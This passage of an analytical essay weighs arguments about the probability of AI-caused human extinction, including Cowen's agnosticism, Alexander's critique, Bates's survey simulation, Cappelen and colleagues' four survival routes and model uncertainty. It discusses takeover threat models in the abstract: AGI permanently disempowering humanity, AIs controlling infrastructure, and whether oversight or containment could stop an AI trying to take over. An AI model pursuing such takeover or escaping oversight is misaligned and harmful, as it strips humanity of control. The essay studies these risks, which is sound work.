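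This is a good reason to distrust a frightening story. If people can produce a fluent argument for doom whether or not doom is coming, then hearing one should hardly raise or lower anyone's estimate of how likely doom is. But Cowen still has to say what that estimate should have been before hearing the argument.

His claim that all futures are distant is weaker. Suppose someone divides the future into 1,000 specific scenarios and gives each a probability of 0.1%. Every scenario is very unlikely, but if 100 of them end in extinction, the risk of extinction is 10%. The outcome can also be easier to predict than the details. For example, an amateur playing a chess engine can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves.

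### Alexander's starship

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander also thinks people will probably survive, since he puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and he objects only to Cowen's reasoning. He had trouble finding a strong version of the argument, so he tests three possible readings on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth.

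Cowen may mean that very few things could ever kill off humanity, so we should stay near that low base rate (how often something has happened in comparable past cases) until somebody gives us a strong reason to leave it. Alexander answers that there are no comparable cases for the starship or for machines more intelligent than humans, and that people can always find rough parallels to support either side. About a hundred major inventions since agriculture have failed to kill everyone, which suggests a risk near 0%. But a more intelligent species has followed an earlier one about a dozen times, and Alexander says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. Users of the forum LessWrong call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

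Both comparisons are weak. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it, so survivors would always find that no past invention had done so, however large the risk had been. The comparison with species is weak because a population can also disappear by evolving into its successor, without anyone being wiped out, and because no earlier species designed its successor or tested it first.

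Even the comparison with inventions, the more reassuring of the two, gives a risk well above zero. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record. It adds one to the number of times something happened, adds two to the number of times it could have happened, and divides the first by the second. This gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. A 1% risk of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths.

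The economics writer Noah Smith makes a related complaint on his blog, Noahpinion, that people can imagine unforeseen catastrophes from many technologies, including synthetic biology, social media and video games so absorbing that their players never have children. He thinks a species that stopped inventing things out of such fears would be making poor use of its time. He is right that "something unforeseen might go wrong" applies to every invention, so it gives no special reason to worry about AI. The argument for precaution therefore needs its third premise, that a very strong superintelligence would be dangerous, and supporting that premise requires facts about AI that aren't true of video games.

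Cowen might instead mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes, so if there are 100, its chance is 1%. This wrongly assumes that the outcomes are equally specific and equally likely. Astral Codex Ten lists some ways the starship's visit could end. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or customers for our uranium, or they might be long dead. Doubling the number of items on the list would halve the estimated chance of extinction, but a pessimist could raise the estimate by listing a hundred different ways for the aliens to kill us.

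The last reading is that people should treat the probability of a danger as zero until somebody proves the danger is real. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans, but nobody had yet studied whether it did. He thinks people without proof have to make their best guess, which is rarely zero.

Cowen had said something close to this before GPT-4 came out. In an interview excerpted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he said he just didn't see the evidence that AI would destroy the world. He also gave reasons, including that AI did not interact with the physical world in a way that would let it do so. That reason went beyond asking for proof and addressed how strong AI was, but it is weaker now that AI agents can break into well-built computer networks.

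The starship example refutes all three of these inferences, but it doesn't help much in estimating how large the risk from AI is. Anyone who can fly a 100-mile ship between the stars is obviously far stronger than we are, while nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be. A closer comparison would be a faint object that might be a starship or a rock.

Alexander also asks what Cowen means by a "distant possibility". It could mean 33%, 1%, or the 5–10% that Alexander takes to be the median estimate among AI researchers. He suspects that Cowen likes the phrase because it lets him sound open-minded while telling people not to worry. The complaint is fair, since even a 1% chance would justify a good deal of precaution.

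### Why ignorance does not fix a number

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is that if you know nothing about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should give it a probability of 50%. He says you need a specific case for any other figure, but you need a case for 50% too.

Alexander's rule is an application of the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no reason to favour one. This works well for dice, because a die has six similar faces and everyone agrees on how to divide up the outcomes. Often there is no such agreement. For example, a superintelligence might kill everyone, leave people alive but permanently powerless, or leave them in control. Someone who knows nothing about these outcomes would have to give each one 50% by Alexander's rule, but only one can happen, so the probabilities can't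 add up to 150%. Giving each a third avoids the contradiction and makes the probability of catastrophe 67%, because two of the three outcomes are catastrophes. Dividing the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" makes it 50%. Alexander's own objection to counting starship scenarios applies here, since "AI kills everyone" and "AI does anything else" aren't equally specific either.

The same problem arises with strength. Suppose, using invented numbers, that we measure strength as a multiple of human ability, and that a superintelligence must fall between 1 and 1,000 and would be dangerous above 100. If we spread our credence evenly over the range, the probability of danger is about 90%, because the dangerous part covers 900 of the 999 units.

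But people often describe progress in computing by how many times it has multiplied. On a logarithmic scale, every tenfold increase has the same length, so the range has three equal parts, from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000. Only the last is dangerous, and the probability of danger is 33%. (This happens to be Alexander's figure for extinction, but he doesn't derive it this way.)

We could also measure strength by how long the system takes to do a year of human work. At human strength it takes 365 days, at 100 times human strength 3.65 days, and at 1,000 times about nine hours. If we spread our credence evenly over this range of times, the probability of danger is only 0.9%.

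The top of the range also matters, and nobody knows where it is. Alexander (2026) accepts in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that AI progress will eventually level off, but says we have no compelling argument for any particular ceiling. The table shows how the probability of danger changes with the ceiling.

| What we spread our credence over evenly | Ceiling at 200 | Ceiling at 1,000 | Ceiling at 10,000 |
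|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of human ability | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| Tenfold increases in ability | 13% | 33% | 50% |
| Time to do a year of human work | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Every figure in the table comes from someone who claims to know only the two ends of the range. None of the figures is zero, but this doesn't by itself support precaution, because an optimist could make the probability as small as they liked by choosing a stranger scale. Cowen is therefore right that ignorance doesn't make the risk high, as is Alexander that it doesn't make the risk low.

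This is a problem for the second premise of the argument for precaution, because people need some evidence about how to spread their credence. For instance, if each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount of power over the world, spreading credence evenly over multiples of computing would be misleading. Someone who finds all such evidence too thin might prefer a decision rule that needs no exact probabilities.

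### Whether a precaution would help

None of Alexander's three readings covers what I think is the best part of Cowen's case, which concerns what to do.

 

On Marginal Revolution, Cowen responds to the objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He argues that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long calm Americans have enjoyed is ending anyway. People will face radical uncertainty with or without AI, he says, and with AI they at least get something in return. He also fears that if America waits, China will build the technology first.

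His agnosticism becomes a stronger argument when he applies it to precautions. If nobody can foresee what AI will do, it is also hard to foresee the effects of a pause or a ban. Suppose a precaution might lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point or raise it by one point, perhaps by handing the lead to a more reckless developer. If these are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero, whether the total risk is 1% or 50%. But even a modest reason to think the precaution helps can matter a great deal. With a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of harming, it lowers the risk by 0.2 points on average, which is worth about 16 million lives in expectation.

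In the starship example, knowing nothing about the aliens is a good reason to worry, but it doesn't tell us whether to greet them, hide or open fire. It would still make sense to point every telescope at the ship, because better information would help with any of these choices. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, is more like pointing the telescopes than opening fire. Cowen supports it and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures. He therefore accepts at least one precaution, and his main objection is to slowing AI down.

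Cowen's agnosticism also counts against his own advice on that question. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, that AI could prolong American dominance, and that no international agreement is possible. These are medium-term forecasts, which he says nobody makes well. Also, a government can lift a pause that turns out to be unnecessary, though it may not recover a lost lead, whereas nobody can undo an extinction.

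### Cowen's later arguments

Cowen has since relied less on the claim that nobody can know. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) reposted the description of an interview in which he said that the worriers needed a more convincing case. According to the description, he also thought they were too willing to give up freedom and empower the state to reduce a risk that is "far from certain". Some precautions would reduce freedom, which is a good reason to hesitate over them. But the lack of certainty is no objection to the argument for precaution, because that argument doesn't assume the risk is certain.

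By the end of 2025, Cowen was placing the burden of proof on the worriers. On his podcast, Conversations with Tyler (2025), he said they should submit their arguments to peer review, as climate scientists had done, and that he had offered to referee for free. In his view, peer review confirmed that the climate is warming but gave much weaker support to claims that the costs are rising, and it might similarly separate the stronger arguments about AI from the weaker ones. He added that market prices do not support the worriers' view and that most superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, do not share it.

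This is hard to reconcile with what Cowen wrote in 2023. If no one can foresee the effects of AI, superforecasters can't either, and their low estimates shouldn't reassure anyone. But if their estimates deserve weight, then people can put useful probabilities on these futures, and Cowen has to argue about what those probabilities are.

In 2026 he also argued that little can be done to slow AI. The summary of his March essay *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, on his Free Press page, warns that America's enemies won't slow down even if its government does. That summer, also in The Free Press, he wrote that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the technology, pointing out that Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. This is a good reason to think AI would survive a financial crash, but weak evidence that it would survive a treaty that governments meant to enforce.

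Cowen's most distinctive recent challenge, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), is to ask why people who fear AI don't buy put options, which pay out if share prices fall. The writer Tom Chivers had objected that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it would kill everyone, in which case betting against the market would be useless. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios include a frightening stage before the end, when investors could still collect. People worried about AI could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts and keep the rest of their money in shares. He suspects they don't because, deep down, they don't expect things to be that bad.

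The journalist Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that people worried about AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. That fits Chivers's position, since someone can expect a boom and still fear how it ends.

Worriers' failure to buy puts is weak evidence about what they believe, as an example with invented prices shows. Suppose a one-year put costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 in a crash, which is a fair price if the chance of a crash is 5%. A worrier who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% over ten years is assuming about 1% a year. If half of all catastrophes would begin with a crash that investors could profit from, the worrier should raise the chance of a crash to 5.5%, which makes the put worth $5,500. But if the same person expects the AI boom to lower the chance of an ordinary crash from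 5% to 4.5%, the put is worth only the $5,000 it costs. Cowen could answer that money is worth more in a crash, as it is after a house fire, but a person can still decline this bet while believing in the risk.

The challenge works better against people who are sure that catastrophe will come without warning. One of them had told Cowen that AIs would already control all infrastructure by the time any humans started worrying about a takeover. In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen pointed out that this man was a human worrying about a takeover. He asked why anyone should hold such a view strongly if the coming evidence won't persuade other people. Someone who gives a sudden takeover a few percent chance, and slower disasters a few percent more, claims no special foresight and can accept Cowen's point without changing either estimate.

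## Two models of extinction risk and the effect of a wide spread

Risk estimates like "a few percent" often come from splitting a catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and his first estimates for them multiplied out to about a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070. But nobody knows the probability of any step very precisely. In 2022 Alex Bates argued that accounting for this uncertainty makes the risk look much smaller.

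The argument appeared in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which Bates entered in an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropy. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if somebody invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would change its approach. Bates's main estimate was 1.6%. The survey behind it predates ChatGPT, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the reasoning applies to any estimate built from uncertain steps.

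### Bates's simulation

Bates adapted Carlsmith's steps to the fund's question and surveyed people in online communities that discuss AI risk. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The respondents estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
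| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AGI with the intended goals is much harder to build than AGI that only looks good enough to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
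| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **All six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |

Bates included the third step to restrict the total to AI that gets out of control, though it looks out of place because it is a good outcome. The average respondent gave a 37.5% chance that somebody would deliberately set the AGI a catastrophic task, and the total excludes those futures. In some of the worlds Bates calls low-risk, people are therefore likely to use AGI for mass killing on purpose. Bates acknowledges this, but it makes the total a poor guide to the overall risk of extinction from AI.

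The fifth step is the closest to a measure of how strong the AGI would be, and the experts differed most from everyone else on it. Putting the experts' 75.9% into the first column raises the total from 18.7% to 24.9%, which closes a bit more than half the gap between the two totals. No other step matters nearly as much, but Bates overstates the effect a little in saying that it seems to explain almost all of the gap.

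Multiplying the averages hides how widely the respondents disagreed. To account for this disagreement, Bates borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer separately picks one respondent's answer at random, then multiplies the six numbers. The product is the risk in one possible world. Bates repeated this 5,000 times.

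In just over half of these worlds, the risk was below 3%. In about 5% of them, it was 50% or more. Low-risk worlds are common because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together, so a high one can't make up for a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the total stays at 1.3% even if the sixth and last step is certain.

In Bates's checks, 35–40% of worlds still fell below 3%, both with only the experts' answers and with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. When Bates moved each of Carlsmith's own numbers by no more than 1%, the results clustered tightly around Carlsmith's original estimate. So the pattern does come from wide disagreement about the steps, as Bates claims, but it is much less clear that the pattern justifies a headline figure of 1.6%.

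### The mean and the median

Suppose a catastrophe needs six independent steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are then 64 equally likely combinations of these probabilities.

| Steps at 90% | How many of the 64 combinations | Risk of catastrophe | Adds to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% | 0.83 points |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% | 0.55 points |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% | 0.15 points |
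| 3 | 20 | 0.07% | 0.02 points |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | below 0.01% | almost nothing |

The mean risk is 1.56%, because each step averages 50% and 0.5⁶ is 1/64. The median, which is the risk in the middle combination when all are ranked by risk, is 0.07%. The mean is 21 times larger, and more than half of it comes from the single combination in which every step is at 90%.

Expected value depends on the mean risk, which we get by applying the basic formula to possible worlds instead of levels of strength. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is about 128 million. Using the median risk would give only 6 million, because the median doesn't reflect how high the risk is in the most dangerous worlds.

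Home insurance shows why this goes wrong. Most policyholders don't claim in a given year, so the median payout is zero. An insurer that set its prices by the median would charge nothing and soon go bankrupt. Judging extinction risk by the median outcome can lead to the same mistake, since that outcome is survival whenever the risk is below 50%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes a later simulation of Carlsmith's steps, makes this point about tails. Using the median of his reviewers' answers gave a risk of 9.15%, but the model's fitted spread of expert opinion put about one expert in ten above 17% and one in twenty above 27%.

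Bates's 1.6% is a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n numbers), not an arithmetic mean or a median. Bates applied it to odds, so a 20% risk counts as 1 to 4, but this makes little difference for small risks. A geometric mean gives very small numbers a lot of influence. The geometric mean of 50% and 0.5% is 5%, but someone equally likely to face either risk would face a risk of about 25%.

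Bates's own results show that the mean must be higher than 1.6%, because the 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves. In a comment on the essay, Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected to the geometric mean and put the ordinary mean of the simulated risks at 9.65%. Bates mentions an average of perhaps 15%. Independent draws from the survey should average 18.7%, the same as the product of the averages, so one of these calculations presumably used slightly different data or involved an extra step. All three figures are several times 1.6%.

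The method worked better for aliens because Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted the probability that the galaxy is empty, which can't be worked out from the mean number of civilisations alone. Suppose that a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would have ten billion civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but there was a 50% chance of an empty galaxy, so we shouldn't be surprised to see nobody. In Bates's model, the quantity we average is already a probability of catastrophe, so its mean is the probability we want.

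Bates's choice has some justification. Forecasters often combine several people's estimates of one event with the geometric mean of their odds, and Bates's data were opinions rather than measurements. Someone might reasonably pool the 42 answers to each question this way and get lower estimates for some steps. But once a person has settled on their own credences about which world they are in, they have to take the arithmetic mean over those worlds, weighted by their credences, or they will turn down good bets.

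The spread also shows what would be worth finding out, and Bates cares more about this use than about the headline. In the invented example, learning that one particular step is at 10% cuts the mean risk from 1.56% to 0.31%, while learning that it is at 90% raises it to 2.8%. Seven of the 64 combinations contain almost 89% of the risk, so it would be very useful to know whether one of them applied. Bates suggests first asking whether humans could contain an AI that was trying to take over, and recommends separate plans for low-risk and high-risk worlds.

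Bates also never argues that people should ignore the risk. Bates compares it to a 1.6% chance of dying while donating bone marrow to a stranger, which would make most donors think hard, and expects most precautions that were worthwhile before to remain so.

### Steps that move together

Both the simulation and the invented example assume that the steps are independent, so a high number at one step doesn't make a high or low number at the next more likely. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" if this is wrong. For example, if the easiest way to build AGI turned out to be copying a human brain, AGI might arrive sooner and also be easier to give human values.

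Strength is a more important common cause. A very strong system would be harder to correct, better able to turn a little access into a lot of power, and harder to contain. If strength alone sets the probabilities in the invented example, all six steps are at 90% or all six are at 10%, with equal chance. The risk is then 53% in the first case and one in a million in the second, for a mean of about 27%. Each step still averages 50%, but the mean risk is 17 times higher because the steps now rise and fall together.

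That is an extreme case, since strength has little to do with whether companies have incentives to build AGI. If strength moves only three of the six steps together and the others stay independent, the mean is 4.6%, still about three times the original figure. Multiplying six averages as if the steps were independent may therefore underestimate the risk substantially.

The answers in Bates's survey may have been correlated across steps. Respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, compared with 18.7% for the product of their average answers for each step. Among experts the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. We would expect this gap if people who gave a high number for one step tended to give high numbers for the others, because the average of their individual products would then exceed the product of the averages. The gap is only weak evidence, since people are also inconsistent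 when they answer long surveys. But a simulation that combines one person's view of alignment with another's view of containment will still create combinations that no respondent believed.

The model also assumes a single AGI, as Bates points out. If containing one system doesn't help contain the next, and each of ten systems carries an independent 1.6% risk, the total risk is about 15%.

### Four routes to survival

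In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) instead ask how humanity might survive AI over the next few thousand years, and identify four main routes.

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into more powerful AI.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
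- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy us.

Catastrophe happens only if all four routes fail. This follows the Swiss cheese model of accident prevention, in which every layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that the first route fails, multiply it by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and continue in the same way through the other two. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a world where AI holds political control and leaves people free in their private lives.

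The technical plateau is a demanding version of the objection that superintelligence may turn out weak. It requires that, for thousands of years, AI stays too weak to threaten humanity's survival, however many systems there are. Quantity matters because millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy might be as dangerous as one superintelligence. A weak superintelligence would therefore not count as a plateau if a million copies of it could overpower us. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI will plateau in this way, because AI can help to improve AI, and obstacles such as a shortage of training data seem more likely to last decades than millennia.

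The table shows some of the characters they invent and the chance each character gives a route of succeeding if the earlier routes have failed. The last row is added here to represent someone who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
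| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Undecided | 50% | 18% | 11% | 10% | 33% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by only a factor of nine at each step. Small disagreements also compound. If somebody gives every route between 5% and 25%, the risk ranges from 32% to 81%. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24%, but 0.75⁴ is 32%.)

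The undecided person's overall risk is the average of 66% and 0.01%, or about 33%, which is more than five times the moderate optimist's. Both give the technical plateau a 50% chance at the start, since 50% is the average of 10% and 90%. But if the plateau fails, that is evidence that the pessimist was right, so the undecided person has to lower their estimates for the other three routes. By the time oversight is the only route left, their estimate is almost as low as the pessimist's. The survival model can handle this dependence between routes, but only if the person filling it in estimates each route assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

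This matters especially for the technical plateau. Someone who is 90% confident of a plateau, and otherwise agrees with the moderate optimist, gets a risk of 1.25%. But the remaining 10% covers futures in which AI becomes extremely powerful, perhaps much more so than this person thought possible. Alignment and oversight may well be harder in those futures than in the ones they usually imagine. One critic noted that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another, and Cappelen and colleagues replied that deterrence works only between rivals of roughly comparable power. If they are right, a very strong AI might not be deterred, even though a weak one could be. Doubts about strength should therefore inform every step of the calculation.

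Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who sees an 80% chance that at least one of the two plateaus occurs must put the chance that alignment or oversight works above 75% to get a risk below 5%. This gives optimists some reason to explain which route they are relying on and why. It doesn't establish the 5% figure, because a person with good reasons for confidence in two or three routes can reach a far lower estimate, and the reliability of such inputs is a separate problem.

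Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that estimating risk from a list of survival routes tends to overstate it, because the list may omit some. In his main example, there are many superhuman AIs, some or all with goals that conflict with ours, and none can take over because the others would stop it. This route doesn't fit well under oversight, since humans aren't doing the overseeing. If a fifth route has a 20% chance of working when the other four fail, the moderate optimist's risk estimate falls from 6.25% to 5%.

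A list of ways to be destroyed has the opposite weakness, because forgetting one makes the estimated risk too low. Dung therefore uses ways to survive to set an upper bound on the risk and ways to be destroyed to set a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates must be wrong. This would happen to anyone who accepted both the 18.7% from Bates's survey as a lower bound and the moderate optimist's 6.25% as an upper bound, though the comparison is rough because Bates's respondents assumed that AGI exists.

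Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare estimating the risk to predicting whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons for staying at home. But that list is reliable because people have a lot of experience with parties. Nobody has experience of surviving a superintelligence, so it would be much less surprising if Cappelen and colleagues had missed a route to survival.

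### Cumulative harm from weaker systems

Even a lasting technical plateau might not keep people safe. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the model focuses on sudden disasters and neglects harm that builds up. She draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as an open AI takeover, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller AI-induced harms gradually weaken economic and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

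Vredenburgh compares the risk from individually weak AI systems to a financial crisis, which can happen even if no single bank is powerful enough to wreck the world economy. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. This seemed harmless for a long time, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Once reserves were low enough, a shock could spread through the whole system. Similarly, AI systems might make armies, markets and governments depend on one another in ways that nobody notices until something fails.

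Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model already allows for this. If relatively weak AIs caused human extinction over hundreds of years, they would have been powerful enough to threaten our survival, so there would have been no technical plateau. This reply keeps the model consistent with the scenario, but it makes a plateau harder to achieve. Someone who was confident of a plateau because they thought no single system could overpower humanity now needs a further reason to think that many systems couldn't slowly cause our extinction.

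The difference can be large for people who are very confident that AI will be weak. Suppose someone is 99% sure that no AI could ever overpower us, and agrees with the moderate optimist about everything else. Their risk is 0.125%. If 2% of the futures with weak AI, which seemed safe, end in a slow catastrophe, the total rises to about 2.1%, and becoming 99.9% sure that AI is weak would hardly reduce it. The moderate optimist's risk rises only from 6.25% to 7.25%, because most of it comes from powerful AI.

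The 2% is invented, and the comparison with banks gives little support for a figure that high. Financial crises do great damage, but economies recover from them, and none has come close to ending humanity. Vredenburgh's argument shows that a network can be fragile when its parts are weak. A collapse would also have to be permanent to add much to the risk of catastrophe, and showing that it would be permanent requires separate evidence.

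Harm of this kind would call for different precautions. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident may be the most likely way to get a ban on dangerous AI research, so they want people to prepare to use such an accident politically. Vredenburgh points out that a system that gradually becomes fragile may reach its tipping point without a warning accident. She suggests something like the stress tests that central banks use to see how lenders would cope with a sudden shock.

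She also sees a problem with rules that forbid any choice with a high enough chance of very serious harm. Suppose companies and governments make 10,000 separate decisions to use AI, and each adds an independent 0.001% risk of catastrophe. Together the decisions carry a risk of about 9.5%, but a regulator who looks at them one at a time will approve them all. Cappelen and colleagues answer that a careful decision-maker should consider how each year's development makes further development more likely and harder to undo. That seems right, but they agree with Vredenburgh that politicians may not reason this way.

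### When a wide spread lowers the risk

Uncertainty about independent steps lowered the median in the invented example and left the mean unchanged. Whether a wide spread reassures people who look at medians depends on which list of steps they start with. Suppose humanity has to get through six dangers to survive, and its chance of getting through each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The numbers are the same as before, but they now describe survival. The mean chance of survival is 1.56% and the median is 0.07%, so someone who looks at the median will conclude that we are almost certainly doomed.

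Here a common cause has the opposite effect and lowers the risk. If the six chances of getting through are equally likely to be all 90% or all 10%, the mean chance of survival rises to about 27%, and the risk falls from 98% to 73%. Uncertainty can also lower the total risk over a long period. At 0.1% a year, the risk over a thousand years is about 63%. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, it still averages 0.1%, but the risk over a thousand years is only about 43%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no risk in any year.

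The general rule is Jensen's inequality. Spreading out the inputs raises the average result if the curve of result against input gets steeper, lowers it if the curve flattens, and makes no difference if it is a straight line. When all six steps to catastrophe have the same probability p, the risk is p⁶. This curve gets steeper as p rises, which is why a common cause raised the mean from 1.56% to 27%.

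The same rule applies to strength. Suppose we measure strength on a scale where the conditional risk is zero up to 3, 20% at 4, and 40% from 6 upwards (these numbers are invented). The table compares being certain of a strength with having an even chance of a higher or lower one, where the average strength is the same in both cases.

| Certain strength | Risk | Even chance of | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
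| 2 | 0% | 1 or 3 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0 or 4 | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 2 or 6 | 20% |
| 6 | 40% | 4 or 8 | 30% |

For someone whose best guess is 2, uncertainty raises the risk from zero to 10%, because the risk is no lower at 0 but is higher at 4. For someone whose best guess is 6, uncertainty lowers the risk from 40% to 30%, because the risk is no higher at 8 but is lower at 4. A small amount of uncertainty may leave the risk unchanged, as the first row shows.

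The real curve probably has a similar shape. Conditional risk can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so if it increases with strength, it must level off at both ends. Admitting uncertainty is therefore most likely to raise the risk estimates of people who expect superintelligence to be weak, and should usually lower the estimates of people who expect it to be overwhelming.

Doubt about how much strength a takeover requires has the same effect as doubt about strength itself. Suppose someone is certain the strength will be 2, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the danger curve begins two points lower than they assumed. If it does, a strength of 2 is as dangerous as a strength of 4 on the original curve, so their estimate of the risk is again 10%. The curve could shift in this way if, for example, governments had already handed much of their military and infrastructure over to AI.

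## Chappell and Thorstad on whether a one per cent chance is enough

A calculation that the risk from AI is one in a million is reliable only if the argument or model behind it is correct. The chance that the argument or model is wrong is called model uncertainty. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks model uncertainty makes very low estimates of total risk hard to defend, and that a 1% chance of enormous stakes is enough to justify precaution. Another philosopher, David Thorstad, thinks this way of arguing lets people skip the work of finding evidence for the 1%.

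### Doubting a low estimate

Chappell builds on a paper about particle colliders. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what we should believe after reading a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report can give only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

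**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's model of superintelligence gives a risk of one in a million. They are 99% confident in the model, and would put the risk at 10% if it were wrong. Their total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.1%, which means 8.2 million expected deaths. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the model is wrong. Improving the model until it gave a risk of one in a billion would barely change the total, unless the improvement also made the model more trustworthy.

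Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

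Extremely low estimates are therefore hard to trust. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low, so the total risk depends almost entirely on what happens if the argument is wrong.

The safety analysis of an earlier collider shows how hard that question is. An analysis behind the collider's safety report put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year, in an argument of about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers found a flaw. The argument had relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, and this evidence has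 the same weakness as a count of past inventions that did not kill everyone. When the researchers corrected for this, the upper limit on the risk fell to one in a trillion per year.

The safety argument was flawed, but the corrected risk was still tiny. Someone who uses the formula therefore needs to justify their figure for P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that hardly anyone knows what this should be for a collider. We have a little more guidance for AI, because someone whose own model fails can fall back on what other informed people believe. Alexander takes the median estimate among AI researchers to be 5–10%. Those researchers could all be mistaken too, but somebody has at least argued for 10%.

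Model uncertainty also lowers very high estimates. A person who is 90% sure of an argument that extinction is 99% likely, and who would put the chance at 10% if the argument were wrong, should estimate about 90% overall.

### Chappell's premises

Chappell calls himself agnostic about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He spreads his credence over several ways of estimating it, such as humanity's record of survival so far, expert opinion and the fate of earlier hominids. He estimates the risk at about 1% this century and considers anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable, but admits that the numbers are basically made up.

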